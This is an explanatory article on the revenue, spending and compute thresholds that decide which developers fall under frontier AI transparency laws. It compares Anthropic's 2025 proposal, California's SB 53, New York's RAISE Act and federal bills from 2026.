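# Revenue and spending thresholds for exempting smaller developers from frontier AI transparency rules

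## What the thresholds are for and what Anthropic proposed in 2025

Frontier AI transparency rules are laws, or proposed laws, that require developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Revenue and spending thresholds exempt smaller developers from some or all of these duties if their yearly revenue, or yearly spending on research or equipment, stays under a set figure. In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggested thresholds of about $100 million for revenue and $1 billion for spending in a post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use a revenue threshold of $500 million.

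### What the rules ask, and why they need a cut-off

Four duties recur in frontier AI transparency rules. The developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests its models for catastrophic risks and what it does about the risks it finds. With each major new model, it must publish a system card that reports the tests, their results and the safeguards. It must report serious safety incidents to a government office, and it must not lie about whether it follows its own framework.

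Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act treats a risk as "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause damage above $1 billion. Its duties are mostly about disclosure. Analysts for the California Assembly noted that the bill sets no particular standard for what a developer must disclose, and requires only that the developer explain whether and how it manages these risks.

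The basic argument for a cut-off is that the rules would add more work for a small developer than for a large one. Large laboratories already do much of this, and Anthropic pointed out that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had frameworks of this kind. A company of fifteen people probably has none, and would have to take someone off other work to write one, run the tests behind it and keep the records.

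*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, defined a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a set value on some measure gets more scrutiny. Its examples from other fields show two reasons for having one. US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping, which spares small firms paperwork. US banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer watch by the Federal Reserve, which focuses supervision on the firms that matter most. Size and danger go together fairly well in banking but may not in AI, because a small company can build a risky model.

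The working group advised choosing what a threshold measures based on the purpose of the rule. Revenue or headcount suits a legislature that wants to protect startups, and test results suit one concerned about misuse of particular AI abilities.

### Five kinds of test

The compute threshold has the longest record in law of any AI-specific test. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that an older Nvidia chip, the A100, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, about 10,000 chips would need a year to reach 10^26, the figure in most US laws. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it. Compute also rises with cost, so a high threshold already exempts most small developers. Heim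 and Koessler would use it only as a first filter, since some models trained with little compute may be dangerous and some trained with a great deal may not be.

The United States and Europe both started with compute thresholds. The 2023 US executive order on AI, in the Federal Register (2023), required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. A new administration revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

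That second condition in SB 1047 is a training-cost threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) priced the computing at the average market rate for cloud computing when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it, rather than at what the developer actually paid. A company with its own data centre would have had to price the run as though it had rented the machines. The threshold excluded salaries and office rent. A cost defined this way is still not fully definite. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found that the question of which activities to count remained unresolved because there was no standard method.

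A revenue threshold, such as SB 53's $500 million, applies to the company rather than the model. A company knows last year's revenue before it starts this year's training run, and the figure comes from accounts it already keeps. But revenue is weak evidence of what the company has built. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautioned against generic company-level tests for this reason, because they can miss small developers of risky models and catch large firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published a few weeks later, took nearly the opposite view, arguing that frontier AI rules should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

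A spending threshold also applies to the whole company, but it measures what the company spends rather than what it earns. Anthropic proposed one of $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. This is easy to confuse with a threshold on training cost, which applies to a single model. A company can spend $1 billion a year on hundreds of modest experiments without any model costing $100 million to train, and another can train one $100 million model and spend little on anything else.

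Finally, a rule can be based on what the model can do. The EU AI Act includes such a test alongside its compute threshold, and counts a model as a systemic risk if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has "high impact capabilities". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the trade-off. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, so testing capability directly removes one of these proxies. But good benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to build, and nobody can run them until the model exists, which is too late for duties meant to apply during training.

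Revenue is a better guide to whether a company can afford to comply than to whether its models are dangerous. Spending is a partial guide to both, since research money also pays for large training runs.

### "And" narrows a rule, "or" widens it

Legislatures rarely use one test alone, and whether a rule joins two tests with "and" or "or" can matter as much as the numbers. A rule that applies only to developers that pass both a compute test and a revenue test can never cover more developers than either test would alone, while a rule that applies to developers that pass at least one of the tests covers everyone that either test would cover.

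The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations or could reasonably be expected to perform as well as such a model would have in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI explained that capable models would need less compute as training methods improved, but the bill would still cover them under the second test. That summer, after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the capability test with the $100 million cost floor and required a model to meet both the compute and cost thresholds to be covered.

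At first this would have made no practical difference, because any run above 10^26 operations then cost more than $100 million. As computing grew cheaper, however, models well above 10^26 would have fallen below the cost threshold and outside the law. A state agency could have revised the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million figure was set in the statute and would have changed only with inflation. The final text therefore replaced the May text's safeguard against covering too little with one against covering too much.

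Drafters can accidentally narrow a rule by wording its thresholds as an exemption. A rule that binds companies above $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending exempts only those below both figures. If the rule instead exempts companies below either figure, it binds only those above both, which is far fewer companies.

### The text of 7 July 2025

Anthropic published the post that day along with the two-page outline it linked to, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. The company meant the proposal for use at the federal, state or international level. Covered developers would write and publish a safety framework, which Anthropic then called a "Secure Development Framework". It would address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as harms caused by models acting on their own against their developers' intentions. Developers would also name a responsible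 officer, certify that they comply, publish a system card at each deployment and keep copies of the safety framework for five years. Lying about compliance would be illegal. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but a company would first have 30 days to correct them. Neither document included incident reporting, which SB 53 later required.

Anthropic said the rules should cover only the largest developers of the most capable models, identified by some combination of computing power, computing cost, evaluation results, and the company's annual revenue and research spending. It gave figures only for revenue and spending, and only as examples of what it had "discussed" internally: annual revenue "on the order of $100 million", or research or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. It invited the startup community to say what the thresholds should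 be, and asked for periodic review as the technology and the industry changed. The proposal reads more like a starting point for negotiation than a finished rule, and it seems fair to judge it that way.

Anthropic wanted the exemption to avoid burdening startups and "small developers with models at low risk" of threatening national security or causing catastrophic harm. This reason combines two ideas, that small companies cannot easily carry the burden and that their models are not very dangerous. A revenue or spending threshold measures only the size of the company, so it would also exempt a small developer that builds a high-risk model, even though the stated reason does not clearly support exempting it.

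The outline differs from the post in ways that would matter in a statute. It would exempt startups and very small companies by "either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold", but it omits the post's dollar figures and its reference to capital spending. The post used the word "annually", whereas "aggregate" might mean spending across all of a company's projects or across several years. Axios's report on the announcement gave the $100 million revenue figure but did not mention the spending test.

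### What the proposal left open

The largest gap is that the proposal does not specify how the financial tests combine with the technical ones. If meeting any one test were enough, every supermarket chain with $100 million in sales would count as a frontier developer, so the revenue and spending thresholds have to apply together with some test of the model. The proposal leaves open which one. A rich company whose model reaches the frontier with little compute would be covered if evaluation results were the only test for the model, but not if the company also had to meet compute and cost thresholds.

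The "or" between the two money tests is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company is bound if it passes either test, or that it is exempt if it falls below either one, a reading the outline's wording lends itself to. Anthropic may also have been offering legislators a choice between two measures. The "or" inside the spending test is a smaller ambiguity. A company that spends $600 million on research and $600 million on equipment passes if the two amounts are added together but fails if they are counted separately.

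Anthropic also did not say whether revenue meant all revenue or only revenue from AI. If all revenue counts, nearly any large company already exceeds the revenue threshold, and only the technical test would keep a bank or carmaker from facing the full set of duties. Counting only AI revenue fits the purpose better but is harder, because someone would have to decide how much of an office software subscription, for example, pays for its AI features.

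Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its status under either the revenue or the spending test could depend on whether the law counts only the laboratory's figures or the whole group's. SB 53 addresses this with the term "affiliate", which the California Legislature defined as anyone "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company in question. Anthropic's two 2025 documents have no such provision. A year later, Anthropic (2026) settled several of these points by proposing that developers be covered if they meet a compute threshold of 10^25 operations and also a threshold for either AI-derived revenue or AI research spending.

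### What each half of the "or" catches

The table applies Anthropic's $100 million and $1 billion thresholds in three ways to four developers with invented figures. Each developer has trained a frontier model, so only the revenue and spending tests remain.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Annual research spending | Passing either test binds | Only passing both binds | Revenue test alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
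| Established laboratory | $5 billion | $8 billion | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| Lean company selling model access | $300 million | $200 million | Bound | Exempt | Bound |
| Laboratory with no product yet | $5 million | $2 billion | Bound | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small laboratory | $40 million | $300 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The revenue threshold covers companies that spend modestly but sell a lot. Such a company might have found cheaper ways to train its models, or might have used distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many customers may depend on its models despite its modest spending.

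The spending threshold covers laboratories that are funded by investors and have little or no revenue, which may be because they keep their best models for their own researchers or give them away. A revenue test alone would treat such a laboratory like a startup, whatever it has built. Counting capital spending as well as research spending also helps to treat similar laboratories alike. A company that rents computers for research will usually book the cost as a research expense, while one that buys chips and builds data centres books most of the cost as capital, so a test of research spending alone could treat the two differently.

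Under the thresholds Anthropic proposed in 2025, the spending test adds little to the revenue test. It matters only for a company that spends $1 billion a year while earning less than $100 million, and a laboratory that has started selling a successful model will not stay in that position for long. The spending test matters more when the revenue threshold is higher. At SB 53's $500 million, a developer earning $400 million and spending $3 billion would be exempt under a revenue test but not under a spending test.

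The small laboratory in the last row is exempt under all three versions, although it has trained a frontier model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build influential and possibly risky models. Changing how the revenue and spending tests are combined does not affect a company that falls below both thresholds. Such a company would be covered if the thresholds were lower or if some duties depended on the model alone.

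## How California and New York came to use a revenue test

Initially, California's SB 53 identified developers by training compute alone, while New York's RAISE Act used both compute and its cost. California settled on a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue in September 2025. New York adopted that figure in 2026, along with most of California's definitions.

### SB 53 begins with compute alone

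Senator Scott Wiener, whose SB 1047 had been vetoed, introduced a narrower bill in 2025. The 8 July draft applied to any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. This bill and the laws discussed below define a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

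The draft did not test company size separately, apparently because its drafters thought the compute threshold already excluded smaller companies. Its findings described developers above the 10^26 threshold as "highly resourced" and as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the bill would not burden smaller companies. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill, warned that the paperwork would burden startups, though it also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was in SB 1047, not the new bill.

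In this draft, the compute threshold determined which companies were covered more than which models. A developer with one model above 10^26 operations had to publish a safety framework (called a "safety and security protocol" in the draft) for its foundation models, including the small ones. It could leave out a model only if it explained how it had decided that the model posed no material catastrophic risk.

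### July 2025: a committee adds $100 million in revenue

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on 16 July, nine days after Anthropic published its proposal. According to the committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Wiener agreed to a second condition, that a large developer must also have had gross revenue above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. The committee's analysts traced the figure to Anthropic's proposal.

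They gave two reasons for the change: compute alone is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate, and a revenue threshold would keep undue burdens off smaller startups. On the first point, they quoted the governor's working group, which thought compute thresholds might work best as an initial filter.

The working group's doubts about compute do not lead very naturally to a revenue test, because it had also cautioned against generic company-level thresholds. The analysts did not mention that caution when they argued for the revenue test.

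The concern for startups is a better reason, but it is unclear how many startups the amendment helped. By Wiener's account, the companies above the 10^26 threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The amendment therefore exempted fairly unusual companies, those whose investors could pay for a frontier training run while sales stayed below $100 million. The committee also struck the finding that 10^26 captured only highly resourced developers. That finding would have been hard to reconcile with an amendment meant to protect developers without many resources.

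The committee added Anthropic's suggested revenue threshold to the bill but left out the spending threshold without explaining why. The omission mattered more than it would have in a law with several tiers, because the July text had only one tier, and a laboratory with a frontier model but no product would have had no obligations under it.

The amendments reduced the number of developers covered but increased the requirements for those that remained. These developers would have to publish the capability thresholds they used to judge their models and, from 2030, hire independent auditors every year. Penalties would rise with the seriousness of the violation, up to $10 million for repeated knowing violations that created a risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

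### September 2025: $500 million and a second tier

Legislators removed much of this over the summer. For a hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote a second analysis under the same title, listing the changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The whistleblower protections still covered employees but no longer covered contractors. Developers would send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, instead of publishing the assessments as the July text had required. The attorney general could no longer redefine who was covered, and the Department of Technology would have to advise the legislature on that definition.

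The digests of successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) suggest that legislators dropped the audits one draft before they rewrote the bill's scope.

Two of the changes narrowed the duties of developers above the compute threshold. The bill no longer covered a large developer's smaller foundation models, so a company with one model above 10^26 operations and ten below it had to describe its approach to only one of them. Developers also had to report most kinds of incidents only if they involved actual harm. The July text would have required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds, while the September text requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

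The analysts gave no separate reason for choosing $500 million over any other figure, but they did explain why the new text had two tiers. The stricter duties would fall on "better-resourced" developers, while every developer of a frontier model would keep some basic ones. The September text did more than raise the threshold, since it relaxed the rule for some developers and tightened it for others.

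The 8 July draft would have imposed every duty in the bill on a laboratory that had trained a frontier model and had $60 million in annual revenue. The July amendments would have exempted that laboratory from all of them, and the September text gave it the basic duties. A laboratory with $300 million in revenue would have had every duty under both July versions, and the September text reduced these to the basic ones.

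The September text also changed whose revenue counts. The July amendments counted only the revenue of the "person" who trained the model, while the later version adds the revenue of the developer's affiliates. A laboratory with $60 million in sales and a parent company with many billions would have been exempt in July but must meet all the requirements under the September text. The change therefore made the test stricter for subsidiaries of large groups, even though the threshold rose fivefold.

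The California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade associations thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he changed it further, partly because they thought its requirements should depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after criticising SB 1047 for focusing only on the most expensive and largest models. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026.

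### The definitions in the enacted text

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the definitions. They build on each other.

A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

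A **frontier developer** is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much computing power. A developer therefore gains this status when training starts, before anyone knows what the model can do. The definition also seems to leave out a company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, since that company has not used 10^26 operations. The trade associations wanted the bill to be clearer about such companies.

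A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The statute counts revenue from every line of business, which settles one of the questions Anthropic's proposal had left open. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company can remain in the lower tier for months after passing the threshold. For example, a developer that earned $400 million in 2025 and $2 billion in 2026 stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2027.

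An **affiliate** is defined by control, whether direct or through intermediaries. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, however much it has invested.

The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue threshold goes somewhat further, because it also reduces the burden on smaller companies at the frontier. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

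### Which duties fall on whom

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must do the following:

- Publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, plus the developer's website and a way to contact it.
- Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
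- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk.
- Refrain from silencing or punishing employees responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the act.

A large frontier developer has these duties as well:

- Write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with the reason for it.
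- Add to each transparency report a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
- Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.
- Make no materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework.
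- Give those employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them.

The lower tier's transparency report contains almost nothing about safety. A developer could fill it in from the model's product page and does not have to disclose whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. Incident reporting is the more substantial duty for smaller developers, but it applies only after an incident has occurred.

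Enforcement is also weaker for the lower tier. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2026), a legal research service's copy of the penalty section, sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for "a large frontier developer" that breaks the rules. A developer with $200 million in revenue that conceals an incident breaks the law, but this section sets no fine for that developer. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes incident reporting as a duty of large developers. The statute places that duty on all frontier developers, though the description is close to how the penalties work.

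### What Anthropic endorsed

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after amendments raised the threshold. Anthropic (2025) approved of the bill's focus on large companies and its exemptions for startups and smaller companies, which it said were "less likely to develop powerful models" and should not face unnecessary burdens. It did not comment on the increase from its own figure of $100 million to $500 million, or on the lack of a spending test.

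SB 53 applies the revenue test only to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so every company subject to the test has built or is building a powerful model. The claim that smaller companies are less likely to build such models is reasonable for startups in general, but it does little to support this threshold. The argument that the rules would burden smaller companies remains, but it is harder to make for a company that can afford a frontier training run.

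Anthropic's reservations were about the compute threshold. It called 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall outside it. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed, but the latest amendments had removed the attorney general's power to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, added a reason that had more to do with the company's own position. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that he thought the bill struck a good balance in part because it distinguished large companies from small ones. He said Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". A large laboratory that supports regulation may be suspected of wanting to burden its rivals, and an exemption for smaller companies partly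 addresses that suspicion. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic asked Congress for a federal rule that would likewise apply only to "established frontier developers" with the most capable models, but it did not give a figure for "established".

### New York starts from the cost of training

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, a month before California added its revenue test. The bill also used dollar figures, but they measured a developer's spending on computing rather than its revenue.

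The act recognised two kinds of frontier model. In the definition that Counsel Stack reproduces, the first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model distilled from one of the first kind at a compute cost above $5 million. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute.

A distilled model can have much of the larger model's ability and still fall far below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's distillation clause addressed this weakness by covering models based on what they were distilled from. A company whose only project was one $6 million distilled model would still have been exempt, because it had not spent $100 million in total. The clause therefore mattered mainly for companies that trained large models and then sold smaller versions of them, and for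 companies that distilled on a very large scale.

The spending total had no time limit, so a developer that passed $100 million over several years would have stayed above it permanently, even if it later stopped training large models. A revenue test based on the preceding year can exempt a company whose sales fall.

As first printed, in the version on the New York State Senate website, the bill exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer took over the developer's duties. Without such a clause, a company could have bought a frontier model outright and had no duties under the bill because someone else had trained it.

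New York's rules were stricter than California's in some respects. The state gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### The 2026 amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul sought the switch to California's test. New York governors can agree to sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, to revise it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act on those terms in December 2025 and presented the agreed version as a common benchmark with California. Singer and Phillips-Robins had reported in October that parts of the AI industry were lobbying hard against the original bill. They thought SB 53 might help the bill's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. The supporters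 did get a law, but matching California's scope meant giving up New York's original tests.

The revised definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) follow California's almost word for word, including both thresholds and the rule that affiliates' revenue counts. They take effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, the main duties fall on large frontier developers.

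The amendment removed two groups of developers from the tier with the main duties. The first group has spent more than $100 million on training compute but has revenue of $500 million or less. These are mostly companies that rely on investors' money or have only recently started to sell their models. They remain frontier developers if they have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The second group is developers of distilled models. Under the new definition, a distilled model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, excluding the computing used to train the original model. A company that had spent more than $100 million on distilled models alone, all below 10^26 operations, would have been covered in 2025 but is now outside the law, whatever its revenue. The largest laboratories also benefit, because the definition no longer covers the smaller models they distil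 from their big ones.

The amendment also extended the law to some developers. The 2025 text covered a directly trained model only if its computing cost more than $100 million, so it would have excluded an $80 million training run above 10^26 operations, which the amended law counts. As computing gets cheaper, more developers should be able to train such models for less than $100 million, and those with more than $500 million in revenue will have the full duties. The amendment therefore removed a weakness that New York's cost floor had shared with SB 1047's.

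New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, which California does not. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's name, offices and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, and a publicly traded company must list everyone who owns 50 percent or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially.

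Large frontier developers must also pay for the office. The department divides the cost of running the scheme among them "in pro rata shares", but the section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If few companies pass the revenue threshold, each may owe a sizeable share. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company that could owe it. The office can add any unpaid share of its costs to the penalty, and other penalties under the act may also apply.

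The most useful part of this section may be the public list of developers that have filed. Many AI companies are private and do not publish accounts, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has passed $500 million in revenue. The list would show which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, though a company missing from it might either be below the threshold or have failed to file.

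### The tests side by side

In the table, "full duties" means everything that a given text requires of a developer, and "basic duties" means the lower tier of requirements in SB 53.

| Text | Test of the model | Test of the company | Measuring period for the company test | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, draft of 8 July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | Full duties for every developer above the compute threshold |
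| SB 53, committee amendments of July 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $100 million in gross revenue, developer only | Preceding calendar year | Full duties, including audits from 2030, above both thresholds; no duties otherwise |
| SB 53 as enacted, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates | Preceding calendar year | Basic duties above the compute threshold; full duties above both |
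| RAISE Act, June 2025 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or a distilled model above $5 million | More than $100 million spent on training compute | All years together | Full duties if the developer meets both tests; no duties otherwise |
| RAISE Act as amended, effective 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates | Preceding calendar year | Main duties above both thresholds, plus the disclosure statement and a share of the office's costs |

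### Illinois and Michigan

Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315. In Michigan, a Republican-sponsored bill, HB 4668, proposed transparency duties similar to California's, plus the third-party audits that California had dropped. The bill was in committee in the state House when Singer and Phillips-Robins described it in October 2025.

Unlike the California and New York laws, HB 4668 proposed selecting developers with a spending test and no compute test, so nobody would have to count the operations in a training run. A spending test may also cover one developer but not another that carried out the same number of operations for half the cost, whereas a compute threshold treats them alike.

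## Federal proposals that add a spending test

In 2025, Michigan's HB 4668 was unusual in selecting developers by their spending. By July 2026, the main AI safety bill in Congress also had a spending test, although its sponsors' first draft had only a revenue test.

### The June 2026 discussion draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a wide-ranging AI bill in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had more than $50 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A "large frontier developer" had more than $500 million. Both figures include the revenue of affiliates. Some press accounts give the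 bill's revenue threshold as $50 million and others as $500 million.

The $500 million figure matches the state laws, but the $50 million figure has no counterpart in them, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out. In California, a laboratory with a frontier model and $30 million in revenue must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but under the June draft it would not have counted as a frontier developer. The draft also had a section on the "federalization" of state laws about AI model development, so the laboratory might have lost its state duties without gaining any federal ones.

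The draft therefore widened the gap California left when it adopted Anthropic's revenue threshold but not the spending threshold. A laboratory could spend billions of dollars of investors' money on frontier models and have no federal duties until its sales passed $50 million.

### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a new version of the frontier AI rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers:

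- A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. There is no minimum size.
- A large frontier developer also had, over the preceding 36 months, gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures".
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such expenditures over the same period.

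Affiliates' revenue and spending count toward the thresholds for both upper tiers. The printed bill misstates the compute threshold as "10 × 26", which is literally 260 operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan gives the intended figure, 10^26.

The June and July texts both set a revenue threshold of $50 million. In the June text, the threshold applied to one year's revenue, and a developer below it had no duties. In the July text, it applies to total revenue over three years, and a developer below it still has the duties of the lowest tier. Spread evenly over three years, $50 million is about $17 million a year, or one-thirtieth of the SB 53 threshold.

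The spending threshold of $1 billion over three years averages $333 million a year, about a third of the annual figure that Anthropic suggested in 2025. A laboratory that spends $100 million in one year, $300 million in the next and $600 million in the third would reach it without spending $1 billion in any single year.

Because the revenue condition is set so low, spending mostly decides who is a large frontier developer. But a developer must meet both conditions, so independent laboratories with almost no sales are exempt from the bill's main duties, whatever they spend. A laboratory that had spent $6 billion over three years and earned $15 million would stay in the lowest tier. It is odd for a bill with a spending test to exempt this laboratory, since a revenue test alone would already do so. The exemption is narrow, though, because a laboratory would lose it soon after it began to sell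 a successful product, and a laboratory inside a large group would never have it.

### What counts as spending

The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" attributable to AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation". It counts them whether the company expenses, capitalises, deducts or amortises them in its accounts or tax returns.

This wording accounts for the difference between renting computers and buying them. Suppose one laboratory rents $300 million of computing a year for three years, while another buys $900 million of chips at the start and writes them off over five years. Over those three years, the first reports $900 million in expenses and the second only $540 million. If both use the machines entirely for development, the FRONTIER Act counts $900 million for each. The Act also adds research and equipment spending together, whereas Anthropic's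 2025 post had left unclear whether to combine them.

The definition is much broader than the training-cost threshold in SB 1047, which counted only the cost of computing for a single model. It probably covers researchers' salaries, failed experiments, small models that a company never releases, and AI work unrelated to frontier models. If a carmaker trained one model above 10^26 operations, its spending on self-driving software would count towards the $1 billion.

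The list does not include running finished models for customers, although this can take a great deal of computing. A data centre may use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so a company near the threshold could change its tier by how it divides the cost between "attributable" spending and the rest. The definition also does not mention shares that a company gives its researchers as pay. The bill's rulemaking section would have a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, write regulations on several subjects, but not on how to count spending. Companies and courts might have to work that out themselves.

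### A new calculation every month

The FRONTIER Act determines a developer's tier on the first day of every month, based on the previous 36 months, while SB 53 does so once a year. A developer that passes both of the Act's thresholds in February becomes a large frontier developer on 1 March. It then has 90 days to publish a safety framework, or until a year after the bill becomes law if that is later.

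Each new calculation adds the latest month and drops the one from three years earlier. A company's total falls only if it spent less in the new month than in the one dropped, so a company whose spending keeps growing stays above the threshold once it has passed it. A company that spends at a steady rate needs to spend about $28 million a month to reach the threshold. At $50 million a month, it would reach the threshold after 20 months, but would never reach one of $1 billion a year.

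A shrinking company can remain covered for a long time because spending and revenue are both measured over 36 months. A developer that spent $1.2 billion evenly over one year and nothing afterwards would remain covered for a little over two more years, as long as its revenue over the 36-month period stayed above $50 million. This seems reasonable on safety grounds, because the models it trained would still exist.

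The monthly test requires figures that companies may not have readily available. Ordinary accounts do not separate spending on AI development from other spending, and a group near the threshold would need to separate them across all its affiliates every month. Companies far above or below the threshold could use a rough estimate.

### Duties at each tier

Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the Under Secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the transparency report covers capabilities, risk assessments, intended uses and restrictions. SB 53 requires risk assessments only from large frontier developers, so the federal bill would require more of a small laboratory than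 California does. Each violation of the transparency and reporting rules could cost up to $1 million per day, whereas SB 53's penalty section sets no fine for developers in its lower tier.

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that meets minimum requirements set by the Under Secretary. The developer must register with the Under Secretary, report catastrophic risks from its models, including risks from internal use, and hire an independent auditor every year.

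The audit tests whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass, provided the framework meets the federal minimum. The bill would also require very large frontier developers to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess continually whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

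The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. This power applies to frontier developers of any size, so even a laboratory with no revenue could receive an emergency order. But the bill would not require that laboratory to have a safety framework or an audit, so the government might have little warning that an order was necessary.

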